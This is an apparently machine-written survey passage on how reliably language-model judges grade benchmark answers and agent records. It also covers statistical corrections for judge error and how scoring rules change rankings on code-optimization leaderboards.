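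The last fall in ICC is only partly due to less careful judging. Without the official answer, the judges also gave the six models' answers more similar marks, narrowing the spread on the typical question to about two thirds of the original, and a narrower spread lowers the ICC by itself. Lin describes the same effect in a separate group of six questions without a published rubric. The ICC was only 0.466, compared with 0.953 for a group with detailed levels, because the judges gave all the answers similar marks, even though they disagreed slightly less in absolute terms.

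The study leaves much untested for engineering benchmarks. Its questions come from school exams in Traditional Chinese, and most of the answers are short. Three of the 12 questions in the rubric experiment are writing tasks with no official answer, so removing their criteria left the judge with nothing to grade against. The most important gap is that Lin had no human graders. The results therefore show that the judges were consistent and scored the anchors correctly, but not that an examiner would have given the same marks.

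*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on similar material. It tested 21 models on open questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. A Brazilian model, Sabiá-4, turned each official answer into a list of yes/no criteria and then judged the responses against them. Two people checked 200 of these decisions. They agreed with each other on 94.5% (kappa 0.82), while the judge agreed with one of them on 89.5% (kappa 0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (kappa 0.64). The judge therefore disagreed with each person about twice as often as the two people disagreed with each other. It more often counted a criterion as met when the people did not than the reverse.

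### Long records of agents' work

Long answers are harder to judge. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 decisions about whether a piece of work met a single criterion. About two thirds of the decisions concerned research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The rest concerned records of coding agents at work, which included every command and failed attempt and averaged 49,400 tokens.

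Two groups of people labelled every case independently, agreeing on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), and then settled their disagreements. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50. It is the average of sensitivity (the share of met criteria that the judge accepts) and specificity (the share of unmet criteria that it rejects).

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
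| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Average human labeller | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges did about as well as an individual person, even though the people had an advantage because their labels were used to decide the final ones. But the choice of judge mattered much more than in Lin's experiment. GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 points higher than the small Qwen3.5-9B on the reports, but 17.8 points higher on the coding records. Fifteen of the 18 judges scored below 85 on the coding records.

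The three strongest judges in the table also made different mistakes. The errors of any two overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while the other two tended to overlook missing steps. GPT-5.4 was more lenient on reports. A judge that is strict on one kind of work may therefore be less strict on another.

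Small changes in procedure had large effects on judges' scores on the coding records. In a test on a fifth of the cases, a prompt that required the criterion to be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested judge's score, often by more than 10 points. Asking a judge the same question three to five times and taking the majority answer helped, but further votes added little because they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

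These results are probably a little better than they would be on a working benchmark, because Peng and colleagues had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check.

### False rules behind correct numbers

Gull and colleagues planted errors in 120 sound responses to EngTrace problems. They changed one digit of an intermediate value in 60 responses, and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in the other 60 without changing any numbers. One response in the second group is about water flowing in a rectangular channel. The hydraulic radius is the area of the flow divided by its wetted perimeter, R = A/P. The altered step has the formula as R = P/A but still correctly divides the area, 6.48, by the perimeter, 7.5.

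Four judges graded each altered step and, separately, the original. An error counted as caught only if the judge marked the altered step as a conceptual or calculation error and accepted the original.

| Judge | False rules caught | Wrong digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

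MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the judge that EngTrace uses, failed to reply in some cases. None of the four judges objected to an unaltered step. EngTrace's automatic checks, which cover only numbers, caught none of the false rules. If the vague label "Other" also counts as catching an error, the best result rises to only 33 of 60.

Some leniency is defensible, since a human reader might take R = P/A for a writing mistake when the arithmetic that follows is right. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also date from 2025, and newer models may notice more. But the result matters for response C. If the judge notices the false claim about the supports with probability c, C's expected score on the ten-point rubric is 8 − 4c, which exceeds B's 7 whenever c is below 25%. At Grok 4.6's rate of 37%, C would average 6.5 and stay last. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 13%, it would average 7.5 and overtake B. Judges may catch C's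 error more often because it is more blatant than a reversed fraction, but confirming this would require a test with planted errors of that kind.

### Why the results differ

Lin found that cheap judges were as good as expensive ones, while Peng and colleagues found that cheap judges were much worse. Even strong judges missed most of the false rules. Differences in what each judge had to do explain these results.

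When Lin's judges had the official answer, they mostly had to compare a short text with it, but without it they had to solve the problem, so their own ability mattered. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Gull and colleagues, also found that judges without a correct reference agree with experts mainly on questions they can answer themselves. Without the key, Lin's judges still separated good from bad answers on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the key, the spread of scores fell to about a third of what it had been with the key.

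Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found much the same with source documents in place of answer keys. They had three judges check whether statements agreed with a source text. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy rose from 57–59% without the text to 78–80% with it. In one example, a chatbot answered that the cost of adding a second floor to a house couldn't be determined from the passages it had retrieved. A judge given only this answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When also given the passages, the judge noted that one of them included a price per square foot.

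A reference answer helps a judge less when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues also gave judges of news summaries a correct reference summary alongside the original article. This removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the article had brought, presumably because judges objected to differences from the reference that weren't errors. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped, so it is probably more useful for grading beam deflections than design proposals.

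Essays are harder still. In Lin's experiment, judges scored the six models' essays within 4 points of each other out of 100, whichever rubric they used and even with none, but there were no human grades to show whether the essays really were that similar. Where human scores exist, older judges did poorly. Hong and colleagues asked four models for one overall grade under a written rubric, and the models' grades had a weighted kappa of only 0.20 to 0.48 with the human scores on one set of essays. GPT-4o did no better than the smaller GPT-4o mini. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades on a Polish qualifying exam for procurement judges differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

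Grading the coding records also requires finding the evidence. Even with the exact criterion, a judge may need to check dozens of commands spread over tens of thousands of tokens, so a strong judge has an advantage that it wouldn't have when grading a paragraph.

The judges in that test missed false rules even though they had the question and the full reference solution and were assessing only a single step. Every number in the altered step matched the reference, so a judge that mainly compared numbers would find nothing wrong. The prompt also told judges to accept a valid step that takes a different path. A reference solution helps a judge detect errors that make a response visibly different from it, but these errors were designed not to do so. To catch them, the judge has to check whether the stated rule is true.

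In engineering benchmarks, a cheap judge is probably good enough for short answers with a verified key, and money is better spent on checking the key. Benchmarks meant to grade reasoning need planted false rules, because agreement statistics won't show whether the judge ignores them. For long reports or agents' records, the judge should grade one criterion at a time and be tested against experts on records of the same length.

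### Length, family and leniency

Earlier studies found that judges prefer longer answers and answers from their own model family. Most of those studies had judges pick the better of two responses rather than award points against a rubric. Measurements from 2026 mostly show smaller effects or none.

Lin concludes that judges rewarded completeness, which tends to make an answer longer, rather than length itself. Longer answers to the same question did score higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But the average scores of Sonnet 5 and Luna differed by less than one point out of 100, even though Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long (about 520 characters against 230). At high effort, Luna scored 5.5 points higher than Sonnet 5 despite its shorter answers.

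That is plausible but not proven, because the two models may differ in ability. If Sonnet 5's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them a small bonus for length, the averages would also be equal. A stricter test would add harmless sentences to an answer and have the judge grade both versions, as with planted errors.

On family preference, Luna's judges scored their own model's answers 1.2 points lower than Sonnet 5's, and Sonnet 5's judges scored the two 0.3 points apart. Neither model gained noticeably from judging itself. However, Lin tested only one model per family, so can't separate a preference for a family from an opinion of one model. Gull and colleagues used a panel of three judges and removed the one from the same family as the model under test. The score changed by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than when they removed one of the other two. They also had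 Grok 4.6 regrade 201 responses that MiMo-V2.5-Pro had judged, and no model's score changed by more than 0.019.

There is clearer evidence that judges are too lenient. The judge in Santos and colleagues mostly erred by accepting answers it should have rejected, GPT-5.4 scored correctness higher than people did in *Unjamming Deferrals*, and Lin's judges were more lenient without the answer key. Leniency can distort rankings because weaker models make more of the mistakes that a lenient judge accepts.

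Even a small preference by a judge for its own model family could matter where scores are close, as they are for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B in ERI. The final score is the average of three judges' scores, so a bonus of 0.18 points from Mistral Small 3 would account for Mistral 7B's whole lead of 0.06. Naser and colleagues report that each judge alone gave the same ranking, which is evidence against such a bonus. Rescoring the two models without the Mistral judge would test for it directly and require no new judgments.

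## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A tester who has measured how often a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones can also use those rates to correct the benchmark score, without knowing which individual responses the judge got wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect.

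### The formula for yes/no grading

Let p be the share of responses that are truly correct, and let Se and Sp be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge accepts p·Se correct responses and (1 − p)(1 − Sp) wrong ones, so the share it reports as correct is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The correction makes sense only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, which means the judge accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones. In this invented example, the correction reverses the order of two models.

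| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score q | 80% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correct responses rejected, per 1,000 | 40 | 39 |
| Wrong responses accepted, per 1,000 | 40 | 76 |
| Corrected score p | 80.0% | 78.3% |

The correction leaves model A's score unchanged because the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. They don't cancel out for model B, so its 2-point lead becomes a 1.7-point deficit.

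The same judge can distort one score badly and leave another intact. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At these rates, the formula leaves a reported score of 20% at 20% but cuts a reported 5% to about 2%. The paper gives both raw and corrected figures and reaches the same conclusions with either.

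Averaging several judges does not remove an error they share. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges read small models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without the final answer letter, and decide whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Their average would still have been wrong by about 17 points.

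### Estimating the two rates for each model

To estimate Se and Sp, the tester compares the judge's verdicts with expert grades on a random sample of the model's responses. Suppose the experts mark 160 of 200 responses as correct and 40 as wrong. If the judge accepts 152 of the 160 correct responses, Se is 0.95. If it rejects 32 of the 40 wrong ones, Sp is 0.80. Sp is much less certain because it comes from only 40 responses, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.90.

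Each model needs its own sample because the judge's specificity depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. If Grok 4.6 caught errors in whole answers as often as it caught the ones Gull and colleagues planted, its specificity would be 0.87 when grading a model that only gets digits wrong and 0.37 when grading one that only misstates rules.

Fiedler's results on engineering questions show how correcting two models' scores with the same rates can distort the comparison. The judge, Mistral Large, rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but its lead in the raw scores was 9.3, and correcting both models with Qwen's rates raised it to 20.8. When two models share the same rates, the correction divides the gap between their raw scores by Se + Sp − 1, which was 0.446 here, so it can widen the gap but can't reverse the ranking.

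Fiedler recommends checking whether Se + Sp − 1 differs between the models before sharing rates. On these questions, the interval for the difference included zero, so the check would have given no clear warning. Gemma's higher sensitivity partly offset its lower specificity, and comparing specificities separately would have revealed the problem.

The rates must also be re-estimated when the judge's prompt changes. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that an uneven mix of accepted and rejected examples in the prompt could inflate a model's reported accuracy, though the test covered only one judge and one answering model.

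### The interval and the size of the hand-graded sample

Errors in Se and Sp carry over into the corrected score. Let n be the number of responses graded only by the judge, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of hand-graded responses that turned out correct and wrong. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

V = [ q(1 − q)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

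and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96√V. For small samples, Lee and colleagues improve this by adding one accepted and one rejected response to each hand-graded group, with a similar adjustment to q.

For model A, with n = 1,000 and the 200 hand grades above, the three terms in the numerator are 0.00016, 0.00019 and 0.00016. Their sum divided by 0.75² is 0.00091, so the corrected score is 80% ± 5.9 points. An interval that ignored the judge's mistakes would be ± 2.5 points. Model B's corrected score is 78.3% ± 7.9 points. Its interval is wider because dividing by 0.60² instead of 0.75² magnifies every error. If the two samples are independent, the gap between the models is 1.7 ± 9.8 points, so the reversal could easily be noise.

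To plan a study, the tester chooses a half-width w and solves for m, the size of a random hand-graded sample:

m = [ p·Se(1 − Se) + (1 − p)·Sp(1 − Sp) ] / [ (w/1.96)²(Se + Sp − 1)² − q(1 − q)/n ].

The rates in the formula have to come from a small pilot. For model A and w = 0.05, the numerator is 0.070 and the denominator 0.000206, so m is about 340. If the judge grades 10,000 responses instead of 1,000, m falls to 200. If the denominator is zero or negative, no amount of hand grading will reach the target, and the judge has to grade more responses first.

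Lee and colleagues also derive the best mix of correct and wrong responses to grade. For model A, the best mix is about two correct responses for every wrong one, compared with four to one in a random sample. Using it would reduce the number of graded responses needed from 340 to about 315. But experts would have to grade about 525 random responses to find the 105 wrong ones, so the mix helps only if earlier grading has identified them. Taking extra responses that the judge rejected would not solve this, because the estimate of Sp would be too high and that of Se too low unless the tester reweighted the sample.

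### Prediction-powered inference

Rubric scores have more than two levels, so a correction like the one above needs a full table of how often the judge gives each level when the experts give another. Prediction-powered inference avoids this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it to combine a few reliable measurements with many machine predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For a benchmark score,

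corrected mean = judge's mean + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the hand-graded sample.

If s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and s_D that of the differences, the standard error is √(s_J²/n + s_D²/m).

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 responses from each of two models on a scale of 1 to 5, and both the judge and experts score another 100 from each. Let s_J be 0.8 and s_D be 0.6.

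| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 4.10 | 3.95 |
| Mean of human minus judge | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Corrected mean | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| 95% interval | ± 0.13 | ± 0.13 |

The models' order reverses again, but the new gap is 0.15 ± 0.18. About 157 human grades per model would be enough to separate the two models if the gap stayed the same. With 100 human grades alone, also with a standard deviation of 0.8, each interval would be ± 0.16.

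The correction needs the signed difference between judge and human scores, which papers often leave out. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that human and judge ratings of models' forecasting arguments differed by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale, across 170 cases. That figure ignores direction, so the judge could be 0.42 points too generous every time, or its errors could cancel out.

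A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the n responses − judge's mean on the hand-graded sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones.

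The method also works for yes/no grades. The table compares the approaches for models A and B, with 200 randomly chosen responses graded by hand and 1,000 graded only by the judge. The last column gives the number of hand grades needed to bring model A's interval to ±5 points.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Hand grades for ± 5 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grades alone | ± 5.5 | ± 5.7 | 246 |
| Correction with Se and Sp | ± 5.9 | ± 7.9 | 340 |
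| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ± 4.6 | ± 5.2 | 163 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ± 4.0 | ± 4.6 | 123 |

Correcting a score with Se and Sp gives a wider interval than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations with 2,000 responses, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when Se and Sp were both 0.6.

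The one advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that the hand-graded sample need not contain the same share of correct answers as the benchmark. Suppose experts grade 200 responses from model A and mark half of them correct, while the judge accepts 57.5%. Prediction-powered inference then subtracts 7.5 points from the judge's benchmark score of 80% and gives 72.5%, whereas the sensitivity and specificity correction still gives the true score, which is also 80%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar contrast with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the share of correct answers shifted, the average bias of the sensitivity and specificity correction stayed below 0.007, while a method that converts judge scores into expected human scores was off by up to 0.14. A tester who can draw a random sample should therefore use prediction-powered inference, and one who has to work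 with an existing, unrepresentative sample from the same model should use the sensitivity and specificity correction.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score and the judge's error rates together, restricting the rates to a plausible range. This makes estimates from a small sample slightly more accurate. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying the method separately to responses with higher and lower judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. If the range is wrong, the method introduces a small bias.

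Their analysis also gives a quick way to estimate the sample size. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades, the judge can at best reduce the number of hand grades needed to 1 − ρ² times the original number. Model A's ρ is 0.75, so its 246 hand grades could fall to about 108 if the judge graded an unlimited number of responses. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for more exact calculations.

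The savings in human labels will usually be smaller on benchmarks for the strongest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed, and the savings they measured were smaller than that.

### When a correction does more harm than good

A correction replaces a systematic error with a random one, which makes the score less reliable if the systematic error was small. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by how often people preferred their answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two responses. They estimated Se and Sp from part of the human votes, repeating this for 100 random splits of the data. The last two columns show how often the resulting ranking exactly matched the human one.

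| Judge | Votes used for Se and Sp | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave nearly the right order. A correction based on few votes mostly added noise, but it helped when there were four times as many votes.

If Se and Sp are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise than hand grades alone, even with unlimited judged responses. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges was accurate enough on the Arena data, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

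With weak judges, prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than correcting with Se and Sp, but it doesn't make the judges useful. On newer Arena data, Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes as the hand-graded sample. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Se and Sp and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone give intervals roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges probably added nothing.

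PPI++ can also do worse than hand grades alone because it estimates λ from the same small sample. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed scores, the correlation between judge and human must exceed 1/√(m − 2) for PPI++ to do better, which is 0.24 for 20 hand grades and 0.10 for 100. They also found that using the same grades to choose λ and to calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Estimating λ on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, avoids this but raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 grades and 0.14 for 100.

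In the worst cases, the corrected score is meaningless. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B in biology, the judge's Se + Sp − 1 was only 0.09. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and its raw score was 69.9%. Fiedler's correction gave 24.4% with Qwen's rates and an interval from 0 to 100% with Gemma's own rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch of an AI agent's conversations, where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number.

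A judge can be so accurate that correcting its scores is hardly worthwhile. GPT-4.1 made four mistakes in 300 EngiBench verdicts. Even if they all went in the same direction, prediction-powered inference would move the score by only 1.3 points, and the uncertainty in that correction would be about as large.

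## What happens to rankings when only the scoring changes

Even if judges made no errors, two benchmarks could rank the same models differently because they use different scoring rules. Measuring that effect requires scoring the same responses under both rules. Published results from the two benchmarks don't isolate it, because the questions differ too. A model that does worse on one benchmark may just know less about the subject it covers.

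### Two formulas for the same patches

GSO and SWE-fficiency test whether an AI agent can make real software run faster. The agent edits a software project, and its edit is called a patch. A script checks that the program still works, times it, and compares the agent's patch with an expert's reference patch. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited both benchmarks and a third, SWE-Perf. Eight submissions appear on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency. All eight use the OpenHands agent software with different language models, so the tables below name them by model.

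For each task, let r be the speedup from the agent's patch divided by the speedup from the reference patch. A patch as good as the expert's gets r = 1. GSO counts a task as solved if the patch is correct and r is at least 1, and its score is the percentage of its 102 tasks solved. SWE-fficiency's score is the harmonic mean of r over its N = 498 tasks, with a floor of 0.001:

H = N / Σ 1/max(r, 0.001).

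Suppose submission P matches the reference on nine of ten tasks and gets r = 0.001 on the tenth, while submission Q gets r = 0.9 on all ten. The reciprocals of P's scores sum to 9 × 1 + 1,000 = 1,009, so P's harmonic mean is 10/1,009 = 0.0099. The reciprocals of Q's scores sum to 10/0.9 = 11.1, so Q's harmonic mean is 0.9.

| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with r of at least 1 (GSO) | 90% | 0% |
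| Harmonic mean, floor 0.001 (SWE-fficiency) | 0.0099 | 0.900 |
| Harmonic mean, floor 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Median | 1.000 | 0.900 |

GSO's rule gives Q no credit for ten patches that nearly match an expert's. Under SWE-fficiency's rule, P's one bad task outweighs its nine good ones. The harmonic mean also penalizes slow results far more than it rewards fast ones. A task where the submission matches the reference adds 1 to the sum in its denominator, and one where it is twice as fast adds 0.5, so beating the reference can lower the sum by at most 1 per task. A task at the floor adds 999 more than a match does. With one such task, a submission couldn't score above 0.498 even if it were infinitely fast on the other 497.

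These are the actual results, with ranks in brackets. The last two columns score the SWE-fficiency patches in other ways.

| Model | GSO, tasks solved (%) | SWE-fficiency, official score | Tasks faster than the reference, of 498 | Harmonic mean, floor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2 (1) | 0.155 (3) | 258 (2) | 0.952 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 (2) | 0.148 (4) | 259 (1) | 0.944 (2) |
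| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5 (3) | 0.225 (1) | 212 (5) | 0.904 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6 (4) | 0.102 (7) | 235 (3) | 0.888 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7 (5) | 0.116 (5) | 164 (7) | 0.767 (7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 (6) | 0.106 (6) | 185 (6) | 0.818 (6) |
| GPT-5 | 6.9 (7) | 0.157 (2) | 228 (4) | 0.867 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 (8) | 0.031 (8) | 38 (8) | 0.613 (8) |

The two official rankings disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight submissions. Five of the nine involve GPT-5, which is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. To find out how much of the disagreement came from the scoring formulas, Chen and colleagues scored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule and the available GSO results by SWE-fficiency's. The first three rows of the next table come from their work. The last row follows from the counts of tasks on which each submission's code ran faster than the reference.

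| What differs between the two rankings | What stays the same | Rank correlation | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and rule | Models | 0.452 | 9 of 28 |
| Tasks | Models, GSO's rule | 0.762 | 6 of 28 |
| Tasks | Models, SWE-fficiency's rule | 0.238 | 11 of 28 |
| Rule | Models, SWE-fficiency's tasks and patches | 0.405 | 11 of 28 |

Only the last row shows the effect of scoring alone. When the same patches are scored under the other rule, Claude Opus 4.5 falls from first to fifth and Gemini 3 Pro rises from seventh to third. Changing only the rule reverses more pairs of models than changing both the rule and the tasks, so the two effects must partly cancel out in the official rankings. Two leaderboards could therefore agree only because these effects happen to offset each other.

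In the second and third rows, rankings by GSO's rule carry over fairly well from one set of tasks to the other, while rankings by the harmonic mean hardly do. With only eight submissions, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the leads are also tiny. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 28 GSO tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27.

### How ten tasks decide a score out of 498

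The harmonic mean carries over badly because a few tasks largely determine it. Chen and colleagues calculated each task's share of the sum in its formula. Depending on the submission, the worst ten of the 498 tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of that sum, and the single worst for 6.3% to 33.6%.

The 33.6% figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, the official leader. Its ratio on one task was 0.00134, which adds 746 to a sum of about 2,213. If it had matched the reference on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to 0.339. GPT-5 ranks ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 because of a difference of about 37 between sums of more than 3,000, and a single task at the floor adds 1,000.

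SWE-fficiency's published results treat a failed or incorrect patch as no edit, so its ratio is 1 divided by the reference patch's speedup. If the expert doubled the program's speed, a failed patch gets 0.5. If the expert made it 746 times as fast, a failed patch gets 0.00134, so a ratio near the floor doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made the program worse. The penalty grows with the speedup the agent missed. This makes sense if the aim is to find very large speedups, but less so if a user would just discard the failed patch and keep the old program.

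Chen and colleagues also tried a floor of 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs reversed. They use 0.5 to show how much the order depends on the size of the penalty, not as a recommended value. Judging by the ranks in the table, the new order differs from GSO's official one on 3 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.905. Much of the original disagreement between the two leaderboards thus seems to come from the penalty for a handful of tasks.

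### Machines and pass marks

Running times depend on the machine, so the choice of machine is in effect part of the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues ran the reference patches for all 740 tasks in the three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each. The machines had the same amount of memory and the same number of virtual processors, but they used both Intel and AMD chips, in generations Google introduced between 2019 and 2025.

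They then checked whether each task still met its benchmark's condition for inclusion. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test, or 1.1 for some tasks with few tests. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the running time, and SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster than the original in all 12 runs | Condition met in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
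|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf's running times varied less between runs than those of the other two benchmarks, but most of its reference patches barely changed the program's speed. Its efficiency tests come from the projects' ordinary unit tests, which may hardly exercise the code that the expert made faster. The −0.03% figure is conservative because SWE-Perf reports only the gain that its statistical test supports.

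GSO's drop from 91 to 39 is less serious than it looks, because the condition applies to every selected test in every run. A patch that met it 95% of the time, independently in each run, would pass all twelve runs only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may exclude usable tasks. For six tasks, at least one run couldn't be scored because of problems such as missing files or a processor that lacked a required instruction.

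Timing noise affects GSO's pass mark more directly. A patch exactly as fast as the reference passes or fails by chance. On SWE-fficiency, the median ratios of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all lie between 0.986 and 1.006. If many of their tasks are that close to 1, a 1% or 2% shift in running time could turn many passes into failures, or the reverse. GSO's rule avoids the harmonic mean's sensitivity to very poor results, but it is very sensitive to results near the pass mark.

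The number of tasks counted as solved depends on the threshold. Chen and colleagues took the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency whose reference patches had held up on every machine, and looked for the best patch for each among ten public submissions. All 450 tasks had at least one patch that passed the correctness tests, 449 had one that beat the original program, and 384 (85.3%) had one that reached the speed of the reference. On most of the remaining 66, the best patch came close, with a median of 85.3% of the reference's speedup on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency.

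The 85% figure comes from choosing the best of ten submissions for each task with hindsight, which shows how many tasks are still beyond every current agent. No single submission came close to 85%. GPT-5.2 beat the reference on the most SWE-fficiency tasks, with 52% of all 498. Someone who reads "85% solved" needs to know whether it describes one submission or the best of ten.

### Answers and derivations in EngTrace

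Gull and colleagues scored every EngTrace response in several ways, so comparing their scores also holds the responses fixed. The table shows final-answer accuracy, the share of templates for which a model solved all fifteen versions, and two measures of the derivation. Coverage is the share of the reference solution's intermediate values that appear in the response. The last column is the share of a model's correct answers in which a program flagged a displayed calculation whose result didn't follow from its numbers.

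| Model | Final answer | All 15 versions solved | Coverage | Correct answers with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.922 | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.833 | 0.912 | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.972 | 0.853 | 0.912 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.720 | 0.892 | 7.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.969 | 0.807 | 0.897 | 5.8% |
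| GLM-5.3 | 0.950 | 0.813 | 0.900 | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.942 | 0.733 | 0.884 | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.881 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.899 | 0.513 | 0.892 | 23.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 0.313 | 0.812 | 14.7% |

Final-answer scores barely separate the top five models. Only three of their ten pairs differ significantly after a correction for multiple tests, and all five models score between 0.94 and 0.98 even on the hardest templates. Across all eleven models, 36 of the 55 pairs differ significantly.

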